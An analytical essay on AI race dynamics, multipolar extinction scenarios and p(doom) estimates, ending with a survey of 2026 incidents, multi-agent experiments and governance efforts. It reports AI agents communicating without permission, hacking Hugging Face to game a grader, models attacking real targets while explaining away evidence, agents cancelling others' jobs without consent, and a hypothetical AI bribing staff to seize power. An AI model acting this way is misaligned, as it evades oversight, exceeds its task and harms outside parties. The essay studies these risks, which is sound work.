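Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls the inputs illustrative. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the best common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. The main version also assumes that each extra year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by 64%. If safety research taught nobody anything, slowing down would not reduce the risk, and even the common rule would let companies go at full speed. Nadia would set the yearly reduction much closer to zero.

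Gan also tries to divide the effect of racing between the contest for the commercial prize and each company's disregard for the danger it imposes on others. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39%. The contest's share depends on the order of removal, which is the same difficulty of dividing a joint risk described earlier. Gan reports both figures and their average.

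In Gan's model, competition cancels part of the benefit of better safety research. If the research became 25% more productive and no company changed speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But companies respond by racing faster, so the risk falls only to 66%. With larger improvements, the faster racing cancels up to a third of the reduction. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety instead makes companies more willing to slow down. Better safety research reduces the danger in both models, so they differ only in how much of the benefit competition cancels.

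Gan's most unusual result is that if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Gan adds that in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

Models like these can show that competition multiplies a technical risk if precautions work but slow developers down, and developers benefit from arriving first. The modeller has to supply the risk of catastrophe, so the models can't establish how large the effect is in the world. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% partly on surveys of AI researchers, so their model isn't independent evidence for a p(doom) of that size.

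Experiments can test whether people behave as the models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that volunteers in a simple race game took their opponent's last move into account, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the game with AI models as players, an unsafe choice earns more in every round but raises the chance that the player loses everything at the end.

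The opponent keeps its winnings, so the game resembles the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), where the risk falls only on the developer that cuts corners. The game therefore provides little evidence about how people would behave if one player's mistake could ruin both. There is also little evidence from real companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies that delay releases for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals, but finds only limited evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work over time.

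### Four probabilities and what it is worth to reduce them

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what a single decision-maker who cared about everyone would do. They divide p(doom) into four probabilities:

- *p*₁: AI that can do all valuable work better than humans arrives within a given period.
- *p*₂: if it arrives, it takes over the important decisions, and humans can no longer interfere.
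- *p*₃: if it takes over, its goals are misaligned from the start.
- *p*₄: if it takes over with good goals, it cannot correct them when circumstances change.

Disaster can come through either of the last two:

p(doom) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ + *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄

Similar totals can have quite different origins. The first five columns below come from Growiec and Prettner, and the last follows from their formula.

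| *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | p(doom) | p(doom) if *p*₃ were zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 15% |
| 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 8% |

In the second row, AI that is misaligned from the start accounts for nearly half of the risk, but solving that problem would remove only about a quarter of the risk, because half of the systems fixed this way would still go wrong later. Halving the chance of a takeover would halve the total in every row.

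Growiec and Prettner match such rows to the published figures of people like Amodei and Musk, but warn readers not to attribute the component probabilities to them. They say that, to their knowledge, nobody had asked experts to estimate the four probabilities. This claim is too strong for *p*₁, because many surveys and forecasting sites, including several they cite, collect estimates of when similar AI will arrive. It seems fair for the other three. Carlsmith's steps are similar, but he divides the problem differently.

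Their economic model then compares the benefit of faster growth with the risk of extinction. In the main case, AI raises growth to 30% a year, and the decision-maker should build it only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage mistakenly gives 0.0028%.) Almost every stated p(doom) is higher than 0.28%.

The threshold for tolerable risk depends heavily on how much people value extra wealth. In the main case, there is a ceiling on how good wealth can make life, so even limitless growth adds little for people who are already comfortable. If each doubling of wealth instead adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit, the threshold rises to 45%.

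The tolerable risk also depends on how much people consume at the start. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive. If they consumed 100 times what they need, the tolerable risk in the main case would be about 6%. The 0.28% figure is therefore weak grounds for a precise safety standard.

The results on how much to pay to avoid the risk are more robust. Growiec and Prettner find that even if the value of wealth has no upper limit, it would be worth giving up 87.5% of all consumption, every year, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. If consumption starts at 100 times subsistence, the figure only falls to about 77%. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. However, the calculation assumes that the money would remove the whole risk, and nobody knows what would achieve that. The value of success justifies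 spending much more on promising research, but the calculation doesn't show which research is promising.

This model does not include a race, but Growiec and Prettner describe two ways competition could raise its probabilities. A hurried industry has less time to work on alignment, which raises *p*₃. Companies may also have to let AI make their decisions because rivals that do so are faster and cheaper, which raises *p*₂ even if no AI system tries to seize power.

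## How extinction could follow even if AI systems obey

Critch argues for coordination largely through stories in which companies hand decisions to AI because their rivals have done so, which can happen even if every system obeys. By 2020 he regarded externalities among many competing AI systems and their owners as the most likely source of existential risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). An externality is a harm that falls on people outside the deal that causes it, like the smoke from a factory. Companies have a reason to make their systems obedient because customers pay for products that obey them, but nobody pays a company to protect everyone else from what its customers ask for.

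### The production web

Critch told his best-known story, the "production web", in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that the story involves many AI systems and many human actors, none of them dominant. In the first version, humanity dies out as follows:

1. Several companies sell a "management assistant", software that studies a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost their whole job.
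2. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it.
3. The most automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities negotiate fastest. They increasingly trade with each other and with robotic factories, until together they can make whatever they need without any outside firm.
4. Software and robots replace the human staff of these firms, who leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap.
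5. Human-run banks are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies. Auditors lose the paper trail.
6. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts can't help, because competition law looks for harm to consumers and consumers are doing well.
7. When everyone finally agrees that the firms are dangerous, people depend on them for basic needs and the facilities are too well defended to shut down. The firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can't survive.

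A careful owner might approve each of the first four steps, and the steps could go far even if most owners refused. Suppose firms with human managers start with 90% of the economy and grow by 3% a year, while automated firms start with 10% and grow by 30%.

| | Output of human-managed firms | Output of automated firms | Human-managed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| After 10 years | 121 | 138 | 47% |
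| After 20 years | 163 | 1,900 | 8% |

The human-managed firms never give in, and they nearly double their output, but they still end up with 8% of the economy.

The last steps are less convincing as an example of obedient AI causing extinction. Critch describes the firms' real objectives as opaque networks of parameters that training had shaped to produce good business results, and these objectives turn out to conflict with human survival. A company that its own board can't stop is not doing what its owners ask. The production web therefore better explains how obedient systems could make people dependent on them than how they would kill people.

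Critch and Stuart Russell retold the story in *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, with a less certain ending. At best, humanity manages a shutdown and endures decades of economic disruption, possibly with famine. At worst, it fights the automated companies or dies before it can organise a defence.

### Why replacing one company changes little

Critch calls the competition behind the story a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends towards the same outcome whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop that friend alone.

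He illustrates this by changing the production web's details, and humanity dies out in every version. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate to keep up and governments demand regular reports on the firms' spending. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the firms down, but that would mean civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

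Critch applies the same idea to war. In his example, two countries deter each other with the threat of total destruction, and each uses AI to detect an attack. One country's system malfunctions and raises a false alarm. Everyone dies, whether the machines retaliate automatically or human officers receive the alarm and follow their orders. More reliable detectors would reduce the risk, but so would an arrangement in which neither country relied on such a threat.

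Critch chose the repeated endings, so they are not evidence that the process is robust. Real races would be better evidence, and their results are mixed. He gives the example of AI companies lowering their safety standards for fear of falling behind, but also mentions policy research that found precedents for races to the top.

The idea is more useful for choosing remedies. If one firm in the table above installs a kinder system that grows more slowly, it loses its share to the others. A rule that binds every firm changes what competition rewards. Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure this way and giving every system a strong preference against human extinction, and thinks both are arguably necessary.

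### Industrial dehumanization

In 2024 Critch named the later stages of this process "industrial dehumanization". It is the mechanism behind the 50% probability he assigns to human extinction after the first AGI systems. What he calls the "machine economy" consists of the industries needed to build and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The "human economy" consists of industries that serve people but not machines, such as farming, health care and education. Once the machine economy can supply itself, it can grow while the human economy shrinks.

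In the 2021 story, the owners lose control of their companies. In the 2024 account, some owners are "successionists", who accept machines as humanity's replacement. Their AI systems can be perfectly obedient, with no hidden objectives, so better alignment would not prevent this outcome. The account does assume that a small minority can gain power from the machine economy faster than everyone else can restrain them. The automated firms in the table, which began with only a tenth of the economy, show how that could happen.

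Critch gave an example of such acceptance in the Future of Life Institute interview. Some AI researchers had told him that humanity would naturally go extinct, that nothing could prevent it, and that the machines would be better anyway. He called this attitude defeatist. People who hold it are unlikely to help stop extinction, even if they do nothing to cause it, and Critch's argument requires only that some people tolerate the process.

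Critch proposes keeping the industries that serve people rich and influential enough to lobby for human interests, and he co-founded a health care company partly for that reason. One reader asked how people could keep that influence without economic, political or military power. Critch answered that humans must keep some economic or political power over machines "almost by definition" if they are to survive, which is true but restates the problem.

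### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar decline that does not depend on successionists. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, but mainly because none of the three can run without people.

| | Why it needs people now | What AI could change |
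|---|---|---|
| Economy | Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70% | Firms use AI labour, and most people lose the wages they would have spent |
| Culture | Ideas spread through people, so those that ruin their followers tend to disappear | AI systems create ideas and pass them to each other |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate | AI profits supply the taxes, and machines do the policing and paperwork |

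The argument about the state has the most historical evidence behind it. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. They contrast these with South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments needed an educated workforce and the countries became democracies within two generations. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive some loss of the state's dependence on its citizens, which helped to create them. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and no country has yet had a government that did not need its people at all.

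They give a small early example from culture. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models adopt the same personality. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily, not only because people liked it.

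The three declines reinforce each other, and a remedy for one can worsen another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This would solve the immediate problem of poverty, but citizens would then depend on the payments. Because the government would no longer depend on them for money, they would have less to bargain with if it later cut the payments or ignored their votes. The companies could also spend part of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people can't rely on a healthy institution to correct an unhealthy one, because one institution's influence on another can do harm as easily as good.

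They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of what happens, like the owners of the human-managed firms in the table. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is booming, which could happen if machines outbid them for land and energy. Suppose a woman spends £3,000 of her £30,000 income on food. If her income doubles to £60,000 but food becomes thirty times as expensive, the same food costs £90,000, and she will starve unless somebody feeds her.

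Kulveit and colleagues say the process "could plausibly lead to human extinction", but they give no probability. Their argument doesn't depend on extinction, because they already count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe.

### Duvenaud's 85%

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, formerly led a team at Anthropic that tested whether models were aligned. Doom Debates' *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)* (2025) puts his P(doom) at 85% as of that April. In August he spoke with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, whose summary puts Duvenaud's estimate at a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. That outcome is far broader than extinction. Duvenaud's 85% matches Critch's total, but they are different forecasts.

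"Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours. He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. If AI does the work, states will no longer have that reason to treat people well.

Many economists would object that people can always find work at some wage, because even a worker who is worse at everything can do the tasks where her disadvantage is smallest. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but replies that human workers might cause more problems than their work is worth. Employers don't hire 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour, and people may come to see using a human surgeon as equally irresponsible. The wage could also be too low to live on. If a machine can do a day of someone's work for £2, no employer will pay her more than £2 for it, even if her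 food and shelter cost £10 a day.

He expects politics to become harsher too. People who live on government payments could improve their position only by campaigning for larger ones, so many would become full-time activists. Governments would find this destabilising and have a motive to take power away from these activists. Some people might also argue that the resources that keep one "legacy human" alive could run millions of more admirable virtual beings. They might then condemn any demand to put humans first as prejudice.

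The 70–80% figure looks high for this route alone. Duvenaud says that aligned AI would also help people see what was happening and coordinate, and that it is "not at all clear" which force would prove stronger, which sounds closer to even odds. Part of the difference may come from sudden seizures of power, since he thinks the most likely course is that people's hold over the state gradually weakens and a coup or something similar follows.

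### Who, if anyone, intends the deaths

These cases fit into two classifications that Critch co-wrote. *TASRA*, written with Russell, classifies harms by whose actions led to them, whether those people acted together, and whether they acted deliberately. Its first class, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harm from technology that no single institution is mainly responsible for creating. The production web and gradual disempowerment both belong in this class. The other five classes depend on what a system's creators intended and whether the system served those intentions.

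Their smaller example of diffused responsibility is a program that predicts people's behaviour from public information. Employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of those people can't find work and turn to theft, while the police use the same program to choose suspects. The arrests are added to the data, which makes the next prediction worse. Each user gets the prediction they asked for, but their combined use of the program causes crime they wanted to avoid.

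A real case is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many firms interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off US share prices within minutes. It is good evidence that programs can jointly produce a result that none of their owners wanted. But people soon reversed the damage, and the production web becomes deadly only because people can't reverse the damage it does.

In Critch and Tsimerman's classification by who intended to kill, a disaster that fits several classes goes in the first that fits.

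| Who intends to kill | Critch and Tsimerman's example | Do the AI systems obey? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots with legal rights dominate the economy, and machines take over the land that grew people's food | Many have no owner to obey |
| A state | Countries program drone fleets to retaliate when an enemy crosses a line, and small clashes grow into a world war | Yes |
| An institution | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its staff | Yes |
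| A few individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until they have removed every flaw in the plan | Yes |
| AI itself | A social media AI bribes an employee to steal an AGI's code, and the two systems seize power | No |

Extinction could follow even if AI obeys in three of the five classes, but in each of those a person or group intends to kill. In the one class where nobody intends to kill, most of the robots are legal persons who work for themselves, and they kill people who protest violently. So none of the five examples combines obedient machines with an extinction that nobody intended, which is the case Critch most needs. His successionists come closest. An owner who tolerates the deaths without wanting them would belong in the first class, and one who wants them would belong in the fourth.

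Critch and Tsimerman also leave out extinction through falling birth rates, because nobody is killed. The omission matters for gradual disempowerment, since people who prefer AI companions to human partners could live comfortably but have too few children to sustain the population.

### Whether obedient AI would solve the coordination problem

If AI systems do what people ask, people could ask them how to avoid all this. The researcher Wei Dai suggested to Critch in 2023 that safe AGI systems could work out the bargains that companies and countries need, unless the systems were bad at such problems. Bargaining raises partly philosophical questions, such as what counts as a fair division, and a system can be excellent at engineering but bad at answering them. Critch had already told Dai that he had no detailed account of how humanity succeeds. His best guess, which he did not call optimistic,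 was a worldwide set of rules or norms on the use of computing power.

How much good advice would help depends on why people are failing to cooperate. Suppose 1,000 companies can each earn an extra £10 million from a process that does £20 million of damage, and that the damage falls equally on all 1,000 owners. Each owner's share of the harm from her own company is £20,000. An AI that cared only about her interests would correctly tell her to go ahead. If every company does the same, each owner gains £10 million and loses:

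1,000 × £20,000 = £20 million

A thousand AI advisers, each loyal to its owner, can leave all the owners worse off. This is the strongest reason to think that aligning each system with its user doesn't solve coordination. But the same advisers would recommend a treaty, and they might be able to draft one and check compliance far more cheaply than human inspectors could. Their success depends on whether the owners can make binding promises.

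Duvenaud expects two obstacles. People can fail to prevent a disaster even when they all see it coming, as he thinks happened before the First World War. Governments may also keep the fully loyal systems for themselves. No government wants an AI to help its citizens organise a coup, and a restriction against that could also stop the AI from helping them organise an effective protest.

Another reply is that an AI that lets its user die was never aligned. This is partly a dispute about words. If "aligned" means that a system follows instructions, then a farm manager's AI is aligned when it sells the last field to a solar company at the best price, as the owner asked. If it means that the system looks after its user's deeper interests, the AI should have warned its user where the sales were leading. The stronger definition rules out many of the scenarios in which people don't notice the danger,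 but it doesn't rule out the case of the 1,000 companies, whose owners get sound advice, or that of the successionist, who rejects the warning.

In 2021, Christiano wrote a story similar to the production web but presented it as a failure of alignment. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, compared the two stories and suggested that they required failures of both alignment and coordination, so largely fixing either one would make them implausible. Critch agreed. This is the case in which two causes each account for the whole risk. It also means that the 2021 stories can't support a large risk from AI that is fully aligned with its users' intentions, so Critch's later figure of 50% has to rest mainly on successionists and on bargaining that fails despite good advice.

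The remaining disagreement was about which problem deserves more researchers. Christiano argued that if alignment were easier, most systems in use would be aligned, and those that weren't would have less of a competitive advantage. Technical work can therefore weaken the race itself, because a company loses less by being careful. Critch replied that he didn't want anyone to abandon alignment, but objected that almost everyone worked on it and almost nobody worked on cooperation. Shah eventually decided that the choice between the two problems mattered less than which one interested the researcher.

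### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that stories of gradual decline leave out politics. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, people have fought over new technologies, and they respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, a widespread belief that AI is about to make people powerless could start a movement that prevents that outcome.

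This is a good objection to treating the decline as automatic, but it is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider regulation and redistribution and argue that these may only move the problem elsewhere. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would make the future safe. He thinks the most consequential disruptions may come from how people react to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from AI itself. In one version of the production web, the prospect of civil war stops governments from acting.

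One of Critch's readers was more hopeful. They argued that most economic and political power belongs to people who strongly oppose human extinction, so the main obstacle would be reaching agreement that the danger is real and on how to respond. They thought AI could help with both, and that a decline lasting many years would leave time to use it.

A LessWrong writer made a similar case about an earlier scenario of Christiano's, in which many AI systems gradually take over important positions. If an AI-run factory used too much oxygen, an AI journalist would expose it and an AI policymaker would regulate it, since the systems would have different jobs and would check each other as people do. The writer put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route below 0.1%. One commenter answered that such checks work only while humans still control the media and the government. Another put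 the chance of extinction at about 90%. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 900, and neither came with data that could narrow the gap. (The writer later became less sure of any upper limit.)

### From powerlessness to death

People who lose their influence do not necessarily die. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners who lost power to industrialists despite their great initial wealth, but most of those families did not starve. Modern societies feed many people who can't work, because others care about them or because the law requires it. If AI makes the economy hundreds of times larger, feeding everyone would cost very little by comparison. The main exception is the industrial race that Greenblatt considers, which AI systems might lose if they delayed even briefly for humanity's sake.

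Extinction would also require more than neglect. The LessWrong writer pointed out that some isolated peoples, in the Amazon for example, hardly depend on modern technology, so they would survive if it stopped serving humans, but not if they lost breathable air. Disempowerment would therefore end in extinction only if machines changed the planet itself and nobody with the power to stop them cared enough to do so.

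The steps of the argument have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Step | Nearest evidence | What rests on argument alone |
|---|---|---|
| Competition makes firms hand decisions to AI | Firms already leave some trading, logistics and product recommendations to algorithms | That they would hand over the most important decisions |
| Automated firms come to need only each other | None | The whole step |
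| Institutions neglect people they no longer need | Some oil-rich states | That established democracies would do the same |
| People fail to reverse the process | Oil and tobacco companies resisted regulation for decades | That people would still fail when their lives depended on it |
| Machines make the planet unlivable for humans | Humans have driven other species extinct through side effects | That machines would do this while their owners were still able to object |

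Someone who accepts the first four steps but doubts the fifth should give a high p(doom) if doom includes permanent disempowerment, and a low one if it means only extinction.

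## What incidents, experiments and government action show

There is now some evidence of both technical failures and failures of coordination. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four break-ins by its own models, also during tests. Researchers have studied how groups of agents behave, and governments have signed declarations and drafted laws.

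### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart from each other and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate anyway and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated grader worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

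The agents believed the evaluation would check how they had found their answers, as well as the answers themselves. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated because attacking an outside company seemed to go beyond its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on. Some agents refused to take part.

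OpenAI calls this conduct misaligned but also lists its own mistakes. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The company did not monitor the agents' reasoning during the test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In late May, some staff saw agents leaving each other messages, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious this was.

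In Anthropic's four incidents, each model worked alone. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left a connection open, and the models attacked real organisations. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. Its researchers then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, with clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September, Anthropic had changed its view, concluding that its models explained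 away inconvenient evidence and were reckless in pursuing a narrow task.

| | What the models did wrong | What people and organisations did wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tried to cheat, persisted with impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted each other's goals | Set impossible tasks, did not monitor the agents' reasoning and failed to act on a warning from May |
| Anthropic | Explained away signs that their targets were real and took harmful actions to finish a task | Left a connection open without noticing, set no limits on targets and relied on one layer of defence |

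Both causes were necessary. Anthropic believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented its incidents. A model that stopped at the first good evidence that its target was real would also have prevented them. All of the harm can therefore be attributed to either cause, as it can when nobody stops the release of a misaligned system.

Later tests give some idea of how much each kind of improvement could help. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The companies ran different tests, so these results can't show which kind of improvement matters more.

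The human mistakes happened inside one company, or between a company and its contractor. A developer with no rivals could have made them too, so they were not the kind of coordination failure that Critch has in mind. The best sign that speed contributed is in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which says that by spring the company was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. Anthropic later flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks and suspects that flawed tasks contributed to the incidents. Competition may explain the hurry, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

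One kind of coordination worked well. After OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July and found its first three cases the next day. The two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

Much of this evidence depends on the companies' cooperation. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. They also relied heavily on "often-unreliable" AI agents to read the transcripts. Anthropic conducted its own assessment, although it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

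### Teams of agents in experiments

People in groups often neglect a problem because each assumes that someone else will deal with it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether AI agents do the same. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, even a perfect program would have to treat 27 people, which is too expensive:

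(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to decide how many cases to miss in order to save money. Either one agent did the whole job, or nine agents running on the same model shared it, with one manager and eight programmers each writing a part.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, where agents built a news recommender and had to balance popularity against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't tell how a team will behave on a different job from tests of a single agent, or even from one test of a team.

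In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Averaged over the models, a single agent's programs caught 24.1 points more cases than a team's. After adjusting for these three behaviours, Srinivasan and colleagues found a difference of only 3.9 points, so diffusion of responsibility seems to explain most of the gap:

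(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 = 84%

That figure may be too high. The AI model that labelled the behaviours had access to the outcome of each run, which could have made it more likely to identify neglect in runs that ended badly. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Putting one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 points on average, though the gain varied across models. Adding a written safety specification from the manager increased the gain to 32 points and made it more reliable. The experiments used only Anthropic's models.

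Those agents shared a goal, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested teams in which each agent served a different user and the users together wanted more of a shared resource than was available. It compared these teams with a single agent that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings when team members could message each other.

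| Shared resource | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes | Value of changes made in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

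In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

Agents in larger teams were often less active. When agents shared a computing budget, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents in teams of four took any action, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. Some other models' agents cancelled or cut back each other's jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs where this happened usually scored higher.

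These failures look easier to fix than the ones Critch fears. In the clinic, stricter instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score to 95%, above the single agent's. In the bookings, many agents paid before reading their messages. When the researchers reran the failed runs with a rule that made agents read first, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without it. The agents mostly lost value through inattention and unfinished work. In Critch's stories, competent firms do harm because it is profitable, so making them more attentive would not stop them.

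*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows more clearly that a group can fail without a fault in any one member. It describes groups of nine agents with eight jobs to complete. In one condition all nine saw the same number, and in another each saw a different one. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts, and the experimenters changed only how they grouped them. With the model Sol, the average number of completed jobs rose from 5.1 to 7.25 when the numbers within a group differed, apparently because the agents no longer all made the same choice.

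This evidence supports one part of Critch's argument, that testing systems one at a time can miss dangers in how they interact. It is much weaker evidence about a whole economy. The largest teams had about 50 agents, and winning one round did not give an agent a larger share of the next, whereas automated firms in the production web grow through that kind of advantage. The simulations also lacked the courts, regulators and worried owners that might stop such firms. They could therefore overstate or understate the risk.

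Remedies would also be harder to apply among rival companies or states, because nobody can appoint a safety lead for them the way an experimenter can by changing a few lines of instructions. Better coordination among AI systems is also not always good for people. At OpenAI, one agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, which helped the group attempt things that no agent could have done alone.

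### Declarations, bills and delays

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists loss of control among the risks. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known dangers, to be able to shut models down even during training, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, and all parties promise to share information about serious incidents.

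Government.nl lists nine states and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call, including Britain, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six states and ten companies. Neither source lists the United States, China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc also notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

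The promise to share warnings is probably the most useful, because it demands little of companies and the July disclosure has already shown its value. The promise of outside testing is weaker. A company under pressure from Google, which has promised nothing, can decide that a test is not "appropriate". Nothing in the declaration would penalize that choice, so it does little to change the incentives in a race.

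Support for such declarations also changes. At an earlier summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed and the United States and Britain refused (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). In 2026 Britain signed and China did not. Neither declaration was signed by both the United States and China, the two countries whose AI race matters most.

By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. One draft would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, which comes closest to the common rule in Gan's model of the race. Most of that draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. The main federal result so far is an agreement that company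 heads signed with President Trump in September, during the public dispute over Coxon's resignation. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the agreement as focused mainly on self-regulation.

The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The delay is less relevant to extinction risk because these duties mostly cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Separate duties for the makers of the most capable general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

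António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned in September that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He can't oblige them to agree, and his successor will have to pursue the framework after his term ends on 31 December 2026.

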